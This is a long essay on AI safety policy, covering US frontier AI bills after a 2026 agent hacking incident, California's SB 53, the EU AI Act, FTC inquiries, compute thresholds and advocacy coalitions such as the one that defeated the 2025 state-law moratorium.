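Congress already had one broad proposal. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a draft of the Great American AI Act and asked for comments. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists the draft's provisions, including reporting duties for frontier developers, mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte's office said that the two had developed it within the earlier framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The first page of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is time-stamped the morning of 22 July, the day after OpenAI accepted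 responsibility. The sponsors might have adjusted a clause that week, but they can't have written the bill in response to the hack.

On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, such as a loss of control. A company that refused could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. In 2023, Klein complained that his friends in AI safety had never heard of Lieu.

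In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill for a federal programme to evaluate and monitor advanced AI. A year later, they pressed their leaders for a vote on it, arguing in a letter that the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They were attaching an old proposal to a new problem, much as Kingdon would have predicted.

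Bills that dealt more directly with the hack took longer. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced security standards for AI agents on 3 September, seven weeks after the disclosure (Sabin, 2026, in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*). By 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy had a bill to make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

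The last and strongest text was the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published in outline on 19 November and as a full draft about two weeks later. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with a revised FRONTIER Act and with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

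Much of what SB 1047 had contained was back in circulation by then:

| Part of SB 1047 | In SB 53 | Similar measures in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Kept | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act |
| Incident reports | Kept | SAFE AI Act |
| Whistleblower protection | Kept | June draft of the Great American AI Act |
| Independent audits | Dropped | California's SB 813, FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act |
| Shutdown capability | Dropped | AI Kill Switch Act |
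| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Dropped | Federal power to block models in the SAFE AI, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER Acts |

The resemblance doesn't prove that the earlier proposals led to the later ones, since people had been proposing audits and shutdown powers for years. California is the clearest case. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess frontier models. The law did not bring back the shutdown requirement.

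The new parts of the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. They would also let CAISI, the federal body for AI testing, limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues call the act the first bill to deal directly with the pace of development and with AI that improves itself.

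The order in which the bills appeared suggests that having text ready helps sponsors move faster. Those with a draft could act within days, while the most ambitious bill took more than four months. Speed would have had a drawback, though. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from a time when AI safety was much less prominent in politics. If Congress had passed it in July, the country would have had a law designed for what seemed possible in June. That law would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, whereas all three December bills leave stronger state laws in place.

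### Whom the sponsors consulted

Beyer said in the November announcement that the sponsors were still seeking input from "experts and safety leaders", in coordination with the responsible committees, but he named no outside group (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Two safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Kill Switch Act when it appeared, but their praise doesn't show that either helped to write it. Americans for Responsible Innovation also said that the FRONTIER Act improved on the June draft but still needed "critical changes" (ARI, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026). The sponsors had asked for comments, so criticism may have led to the improvements, but there is no evidence linking a particular change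 to a particular group.

AI companies were trying to be consulted. OpenAI wrote to congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". Anthropic circulated its own complete draft bill, which Politico obtained in October.

In September, the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, had been negotiating a bill of their own. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. People with knowledge of the talks told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was the main motive. This counts somewhat against Klein's advice, because Coxon's warning carried weight due to his having been working inside the company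 he warned about, and any advocate's record on smaller bills seems to have mattered little. But although Coxon gave the senators a reason to act, they still needed a text for the bill.

The better evidence for peripheral work concerns the lawmakers. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their evaluation bill in September 2025 and a bill to keep AI companions away from children a month later. A group that helped their staff with the children's bill would have got to know two senators who were already committed to legislating on frontier AI. Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that early help to legislators like these should be worthwhile. But neither senator's record shows that any safety group gained a role in this way.

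Encode, which does have a record on smaller bills, publicly attacked Anthropic's draft in the autumn. Calvin noted that the draft would have a court weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Anthropic's head of federal affairs then conceded that the wording on preemption was not precise enough and promised to revise it. Calvin's criticism drew on legal knowledge he had gained mainly by working on frontier AI bills.

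### When attention produces no law

By 4 December, Congress had passed none of these bills. The SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER Act had lost Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, although Trahan was still talking to him. All unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors have to start again.

In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a problem and a choice of proposals, but not the political conditions to act on them. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. By 16 September the window for action before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the elections (Everett and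 Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats have since won control of Congress, so the politics may be different in January.

When Wiblin asked Klein whether a catastrophe would make stronger rules possible, Klein said that a million deaths would, but that for a couple of deaths at a time, Wiblin should look at American gun laws. He argued that attention can even get in the way, because a heated issue is harder to settle than one that a committee handles quietly. The gun comparison is slightly less bleak than he made it sound, because Congress passed its first major gun safety law in decades in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. But that law was modest, and it came after many earlier shootings had produced nothing.

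The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. In early December, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Advocates who had prepared only bills for Congress might have had nothing suitable to offer the SI Force.

Timing is another problem. Klein worried that AI "doesn't look that bad until it's too late". Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act at once, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, though the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

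An incident can also lead lawmakers to favour the wrong remedy. Klein expected the response to fit the event, so a power failure would lead to rules on AI in power systems. The hack led to bills on agent security and liability for hacking, which would do little about a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Senator John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control themselves, and he thought it was the only AI bill with a chance in the near term. A switch controlled by the developer may not help much if the developer is slow to admit that something has gone wrong.

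Anyone can reuse ready-made wording, including people who want weaker rules. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and uses the definition to decide what companies must plan for and disclose. According to Politico, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill used similar figures, but to limit when the government could block a model at all.

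### Working while governments are not interested

Before 2026, the usual difficulty was governments' lack of interest in AI safety. JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in early 2025 that he was not there to talk about it. After that, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, which recommends three kinds of work. Advocates can make better arguments to officials and the public. They can accept the current level of interest and find policies that reduce AI risk while serving some other goal. They can also write blueprints for regulation that is not yet politically possible, so that the text is ready if an incident changes minds.

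She thinks advocates should ideally do all three at once, with different organisations sharing the work. The second comes closest to peripheral work, though her examples are more closely tied to catastrophic risk than a chatbot bill is. They include AI-assisted vaccine development, government teams that can track what AI systems can do, and preparation for AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. Preparation for such attacks would have been of some use to a government in July 2026, whatever it thought about extinction.

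Whittlestone adds the condition that the policy must actually serve its stated goal, not just use it as a pretext for AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's Safe AI for Kids Act would meet this condition if testing chatbots before release protects children well enough to justify the cost, even if no regulator ever applies the same method to frontier AI.

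## How early laws and agencies shape later ones

Regulators sometimes extend an old law to a new subject. In June 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had enough signatures to put a privacy measure on California's ballot. The state's legislators can't freely amend a law that voters have passed, so they wrote their own privacy bill and passed it within about a week. Mactaggart then withdrew his measure. The bill borrowed from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that had taken effect a month earlier. In 2020 Mactaggart put a stronger law on the ballot, and voters approved it. It created a state privacy agency and required it to write rules on automated decisions. The rules, which the agency finished in 2025, let people opt out, with exceptions, when a company uses software to decide matters such as whether to hire them.

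Path dependence is the tendency of early decisions to narrow later choices, and this history contains three forms of it. The 2020 law is hard to change because legislators may amend it only to further its purpose. Californian drafters copied ideas and definitions from Europe. The law also created an agency with staff, a budget and power over a subject that few voters are likely to have had in mind.

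Early drafts of the agency's rules applied to AI more broadly, but its board narrowed them after business groups and Governor Newsom objected. The final rules cover decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, and do not address catastrophic risk. An existing agency makes later rules easier to write, but whoever has influence at the time still decides what goes into them.

### Evergreen text

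In the 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, Jared Brown contrasted "evergreen" policies, which last and adapt as AI changes, with technology laws written for the problems of their day, which soon became outdated or even harmful.

Nicolas Moës said that when officials review a law after ten or fifteen years, they reuse whole passages almost word for word. Advocates could therefore put safety requirements into a law on fairness or deception now and see them reappear later, even if the advocates had lost all their influence by then. His examples were robustness (a system keeps working in conditions its makers did not expect), corrigibility (people can correct it or shut it down) and value alignment (it pursues what people actually want). Brown added that legislators dislike fundamental reforms, so they would be unlikely to remove such requirements.

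This route needs much less trust than influence through access, because a staffer who copies a paragraph doesn't have to know who wrote it. But Brown's two conditions can conflict. Copying preserves bad wording as well as good, so a passage can last for decades without adapting.

Laws also influence rules in other countries. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the EU's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". It arises partly because companies often find it simpler to follow EU rules everywhere than to run a separate product for Europe, and partly because governments copy the laws themselves. Moës said that legislators from Brazil, Japan and India were coming to the Commission for the text of the GDPR. Brown wanted to add a "Sacramento effect", since California alone would be one of the world's largest economies. He was less sure that this influence would last,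 because criticism of the European and Californian privacy laws might encourage other governments to write their own rules first.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is a newer example. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, credits it with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This helps people who want disclosure rules in more states, but a law that other states copy can also limit how strict their laws are. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on risky releases when Governor Hochul brought the bill close to California's law.

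### Close referendums and how long a win lasts

Moës and Brown based their claim that laws are sticky on experience. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist at Stanford University, tried to measure how sticky they are. His paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), tracks more than 800 policies put to close referendums in American states since 1900.

Freitas-Groff looked only at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, which is usually 50%. Comparing all passed and failed measures would be misleading, because a popular policy is more likely both to pass and to survive. But a measure that got 50.3% had hardly more support than one that got 49.7%, and bad weather could have reversed either result. If the narrow winners and narrow losers were otherwise alike, any later difference between them must come from passage itself. Economists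 call this method a regression discontinuity design.

He then checked whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years. Passage raised the chance of this by more than 40 percentage points after 20, 40 and 100 years. A century after the vote, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers eventually passed, mostly in the first few years or decades.

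People who estimate the value of advocacy had often assumed that winning a vote brings a policy forward by about five years. Freitas-Groff thinks the true figure is more than ten times as long. He found no sign that only trivial policies survive, whether he judged their importance himself or used official cost forecasts.

His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A referendum makes a subject prominent for a while, and afterwards nobody has much reason to reopen it. He did not find that voters changed their minds once a policy was in force, or that policies built up their own support.

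A narrow defeat can leave room for another attempt, as it did for SB 1047. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studied local votes on preserving land. Municipalities that lost a first vote did not systematically revise their approach before trying again, but voters seemed to respond well when a municipality did make changes.

The explanation Freitas-Groff favours gives reason to doubt that this applies fully to AI, since attention to AI has been rising. He found less persistence for policies that affected more people directly or had more news coverage before the vote, and where legislators had more room to bargain. In Congress, proposals that failed often passed later in a weaker form, so the initial defeat mattered less. A federal AI law would probably have all of these features.

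Freitas-Groff also measured something narrower than Moës's path dependence. He studied whether a policy stays in place, while Moës claims that a policy shapes the laws that come after it. Freitas-Groff saw only slight signs of such effects, and he looked for them only within the same policy. His data don't show whether a law on children's chatbots makes a law on frontier models more likely.

A law can also remain in force after it stops having any effect. Freitas-Groff warned that technology might limit a policy's effects sooner than politics does, and he mentioned AI transforming the world as one reason to count fewer years of impact. For someone who expects the decisive period to come within a decade, a policy that lasts a century is worth little more than one that lasts ten years. The study still gives that person a reason to care about close votes now, and an equally good reason to worry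 about helping to pass a bad law.

### The EU AI Act

Moës predicted in 2020 that the first European AI law would "shape the box" in which later law could develop. The European Commission published its proposal fourteen months later and modelled it on product-safety law, the kind that covers lifts and toys.

Under that approach, a company's duties depend on what its system is for. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. It classed others as high-risk, including software that sorts job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Makers of high-risk systems would have to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that their systems met the requirements before selling them. Most other uses would carry few duties or none.

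This suits a program that screens CVs, but a general-purpose model has no single use, and the proposal had no rules for such models. A small company that built a hiring tool on someone else's model could have faced the full set of duties while the model's developer faced none.

Two groups of safety advocates raised the problem early. The Future of Life Institute did so in its comments to the Commission in August 2021, and The Future Society, Moës's organisation, also campaigned for rules on general-purpose models. The Slovenian government, then chairing the Council, added these models to a draft that November, mostly to exempt them. In May 2022 the French government, the next chair, proposed duties for them. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but ministers' officials had settled the wording before the release.

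The Council's rules were limited, leaving the Commission to work out later how the high-risk requirements would apply. The Parliament went further. In April 2023, its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, signed an open letter with ten other members in response to the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the largest models. They found some of the call alarmist but shared part of the concern, and promised rules designed for powerful general-purpose AI. That same month, researchers and organizations known for work on bias and corporate power, including Timnit Gebru and the AI Now Institute, published a brief against excluding such models from the law.

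American technology companies wanted the duties to fall mainly on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. The next month, negotiators agreed to keep binding rules but made most of them fairly light.

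Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the models from theft, and test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A code of practice from July 2025 describes how to comply. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

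A bill about hiring software and credit scores thus led to European rules on loss of control, which is the strongest example in AI policy of the route that Moës described. Anyone who had dismissed the 2021 proposal as peripheral would have missed three years in which the text was open to change. Early participation also seems to have done some good, since general-purpose AI was in the draft before ChatGPT made it famous. But ChatGPT would have made the gap hard to ignore whoever had been in Brussels, and the stronger rules came after it. The Future of Life Institute and The Future Society were also using the broad bill to seek rules on advanced AI itself, which is different from helping with someone else's provisions on credit scores in the hope of a later favour.

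The act has been easier to reopen than Moës expected. It entered into force in August 2024, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend it. The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to delay those duties until December 2027 for most listed uses, and until August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. They also agreed to ban AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent. In 2025 the Commission gave up on a related proposal, published in 2022, that was meant to make it easier for people to sue over harm from AI.

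The original core of the law has therefore been delayed, while the chapter that negotiators added for general-purpose models has kept to its timetable. Those duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The amendments moved dates and reduced paperwork but kept the law's basic structure, as Moës predicted, although lawmakers reopened the law sooner than he expected.

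In January 2024, before the act was adopted, the Commission set up an AI Office within its own departments. The office now enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models. Within two years of creating it, the Commission proposed in its amendments that the office take over supervision of many products whose makers also developed the underlying model.

Something similar happened in Washington. The Biden administration set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's standards agency in 2023. The Trump administration disliked the emphasis on safety but kept the institute open, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The SAFE AI Act would give it power over the pace of development. The institute had no statute of its own and little protection from a hostile administration, but it survived long enough for legislators to build on it. A body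 that can test models seems useful to governments with quite different opinions about the danger.

### Consumer law and frontier AI

The oldest law now in use against frontier AI companies dates from 1914, when Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against the seller of an obesity cure, because the commission had not shown that the seller's claims hurt competitors. Congress responded in 1938 by also banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which let the FTC act when only customers were harmed.

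The phrase names no product or technology, and the FTC has applied it widely. From the early 2000s it took action against companies with careless data security, although Congress had passed no general law on the subject. The hotel group Wyndham challenged this after hackers stole its guests' payment details, and a federal appeals court sided with the FTC in 2015.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. By the following summer it was also investigating safety at frontier AI developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards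 and privacy policies. Later that month the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

The inquiry into children's chatbots came a year before the one into frontier safety, as supporters of peripheral work would predict. But no public evidence shows that the first led to the second, and the incidents of summer 2026 are enough to explain the second.

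Consumer law only partly fits catastrophic risk. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits don't outweigh it. A model that breaks into another company's servers may not injure consumers in any obvious way. Deception is probably easier to establish, since the FTC only has to show that a company misled its customers about something that mattered to them. This gives disclosure laws such as SB 53 a second use, because when a developer publishes a safety plan and then ignores it, the FTC can compare the plan with what the developer did.

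Broad wording also gives an agency's leaders wide discretion. In 2024 the FTC imposed an order on Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. In December 2025, under the same statute but new leadership, it cancelled the order, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing burdens on AI. Congress can also punish an agency that stretches its powers. After the FTC proposed in 1978 to restrict television advertising to children, Congress cut back its authority and briefly let its funding lapse.

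Private groups can also use old laws. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026). They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

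California's main law of this kind bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and a court can order a company to stop one. Anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public until 2004, when voters limited private suits to plaintiffs who had lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court allowed an organisation to sue if it had spent resources responding to the practice, as long as it had not done so merely to prepare the lawsuit. The nonprofits will presumably have to meet that test before a judge considers whether building a dangerous model is unfair. The judge might then decide that legislators should settle whether to halt frontier AI. The suit has at least given a court a chance to consider a remedy that no bill in Congress would impose immediately.

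Some critics think applying existing laws is the better way to regulate AI. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argued in September that mass panic makes sound policy harder to produce, and asked why anyone should panic when lawmakers "could just use existing laws". If those laws reach far enough, safety advocates have less need to help write new ones about chatbots, and might do more good by hiring lawyers who know consumer law.

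The history of the FTC is good evidence that a law can apply to problems its drafters never imagined, but weaker evidence that anyone can plan for this. The legislators of 1938 were thinking about quack medicines, and their wording covers AI because it describes a kind of misconduct without naming a technology. An advocate who helps draft a chatbot bill could do the same by writing a duty to prevent foreseeable serious harm instead of a list of forbidden features. However, companies would then know less about what they must do, and a future agency could read the duty narrowly.

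### When the threshold is out of date

Laws on frontier AI have to define which models they cover. Most have relied on a number, usually the amount of computation used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A developer can estimate this amount before training begins, and for years models trained with more computation were generally more capable.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order treated this threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department set a better one. California's SB 1047 used the same number a few months later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but governments kept adopting the threshold. SB 53 used it that September, the RAISE Act followed, and South Korea's government chose it for the safety duties in its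 own AI law. Several permanent laws now include this temporary figure, which is the kind of copying that Moës described.

The laws do not all count the same things:

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order (revoked) | 10^26 | Computation used to train the model, without further detail |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer |
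| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, for systemic risk | 10^25 | All computation meant to improve the model before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and making synthetic training data |

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A user of the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, had confirmed that this figure includes the later stages of training. SB 53 also counts those stages, so the comparison with the law is fair.

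So some of the most capable models in the world fall below the threshold that California and New York set to identify such models. Anthropic probably remains subject to SB 53, because the law covers any developer that has trained or started to train even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought Kaplan's statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above it. If Anthropic is still covered, its employees keep their whistleblower protections. But the duty to publish a report before release applies only to models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway. A less careful developer with equally efficient methods might never cross the threshold, and would then have no duties under SB 53.

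The choice of what a law counts matters even more when developers use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. The smaller model can gain much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the computation. California's SB 53 does not mention the computation that went into the larger model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 closed this gap by covering models distilled from a frontier model, but later amendments reopened it by replacing the bill's definition with California's.

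The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is covered by EU law but not by California's. Anthropic's draft bill for Congress also used 10^25. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm startups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

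Sacks's complaint and the problem with 10^26 can both be right. Better training methods let a developer reach a given level of ability with less computation, so dangerous models fall below a fixed threshold. Ordinary firms also come to exceed that threshold, because cheaper chips let more companies afford any given amount of computation. SB 53 addresses the problem for ordinary firms by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but it has no equivalent answer for dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

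Treaties face the same difficulty. backslashN noted that most proposals for an international agreement on AI depend on monitoring large computing clusters, and feared that smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Nesov, who was less alarmed, guessed that new methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third, so that a model like the first version of Fable would still need around 10^26 operations. These are outsiders' estimates, but on either view a negotiator who wrote 10^26 into a treaty in 2023 would want to change it now.

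Lawmakers might be able to measure ability more directly by using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss falls as models improve, and unlike a count of operations, it reflects better methods as well as more computation. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross each limit until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but he warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a law based on loss alone would miss any ability gained there.

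Any measure that lawmakers choose in 2027 could be out of date by 2030, so the procedure for changing it may matter more than the initial choice. The EU has a better procedure than California. The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law, and can classify a model below it as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

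## Alliances with groups that have other concerns

California's frontier AI law applies only as long as Congress doesn't override it. In the summer of 2025, three months before Governor Newsom signed that law, Congress came close to barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Safety advocates had neither the votes nor the money to prevent this alone. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and venture capitalists has reported raising more than $75 million. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people. A movement that small needs a coalition of groups that have different aims but act together on a particular decision.

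### Agreeing on a measure without agreeing on the reasons

A parents' group and an AI safety group might both support a bill that makes companies test chatbots before release. The parents' group supports it because chatbots have encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and the safety group because a future model might help someone make a pathogen. Neither group has to accept the other's reason. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 is a famous example. The philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where people of opposed beliefs said they agreed on the list of rights, provided nobody asked them why.

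In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed such agreements between people who worry about AI's near-term harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers. Stix had coordinated the expert group that wrote ethical principles for the European Commission before the AI Act. She and Maas set two conditions. The underlying disagreement must be hard to resolve, at least in the time available, and both sides must want to deal with the same urgent practical problem.

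They expected that the two sides could agree on military AI, disinformation, norms for publishing risky research, and systems that manipulate people. People concerned with present harms object to companies and governments steering what citizens think, while those concerned with long-term risks fear that a single generation could use manipulative systems to fix its values in place forever. Both could support a law that makes companies disclose who is behind a system and what it is for.

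Stix and Maas admitted three limits:

- The agreement may be brittle. The partners have not explored where they differ, so they can't tell which later question will split them.
- It is a stopgap. If the partners settle on a policy quickly, they may never have the conversation that would have led both to prefer a better one.
- It may be empty. Partners who agree only that developers should be "responsible" have produced another statement of principles, so Stix and Maas wanted agreements tied to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

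They also conceded that calling AI policy urgent is itself a judgement that others might dispute.

Their historical evidence is thin. They contrasted two successes with nanotechnology, where a public quarrel between two scientists in 2003 made the field look hopelessly divided. In the first success, biologists agreed on safety standards for genetic engineering at Asilomar in 1975. In the second, a network of scientists and strategists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Both involved experts who mostly thought alike, which is rather different from an alliance between a parents' group and people who fear extinction. The 2025 fight over state AI laws is a closer test of that kind of alliance.

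### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by a single vote. One clause set a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing most of their AI laws. Because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, Democrats could not filibuster this one, but every clause had to affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, so a state that wanted a share would have had to suspend its AI laws.

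The opposition was unusually mixed:

- Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 260 state legislators from all fifty states and 17 Republican governors.
- Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media expected to lose state laws on chatbots and social media.
- Musicians' organisations wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which bans unauthorised AI imitations of a performer's voice.
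- Populist conservatives, including Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley, saw a gift to technology companies they already distrusted.
- Among safety advocates, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode campaigned against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast.

Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republican votes would be enough to remove it. Cruz tried to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and on 29 June the two agreed on a five-year moratorium. It would have exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too heavily. She withdrew her support a day later. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, calls her the primary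 blocker of the moratorium. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump and GOP lawmakers push for new national AI legislation*, she argued that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed federal protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA).

Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium clause. The tally overstates the opposition. The moratorium had a fair chance of passing two days earlier, but once Blackburn changed her mind, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for a measure that was going to fail. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

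Cruz's concessions when he needed votes are the best clue to how much safety advocates contributed. He made exceptions for children and for performers, which suggests he thought those were the concerns that could defeat him, but none for laws on catastrophic risk. Blackburn said she backed out because of concerns about children, creators and conservatives. The states would have objected to losing their powers regardless of what safety advocates did.

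Some of the safety advocates' arguments did come from unexpected people. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a populist Republican who had voted for the budget bill, said she had not known that it contained the moratorium. She objected mainly on grounds of states' rights, but added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. She could easily have thought of that herself. Safety advocates may also have helped by drafting letters and alerting other groups, which would leave little public trace. Still, the moratorium would probably have failed without the safety advocates.

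Safety advocates gained a great deal from the moratorium's failure, though. Had it passed, a state that wanted the broadband money could not have enforced a law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That is a very good result for a small movement to get from an alliance. The laws safety advocates care about most survived because of groups with no particular interest in those laws.

### How one ally can leave with its own law

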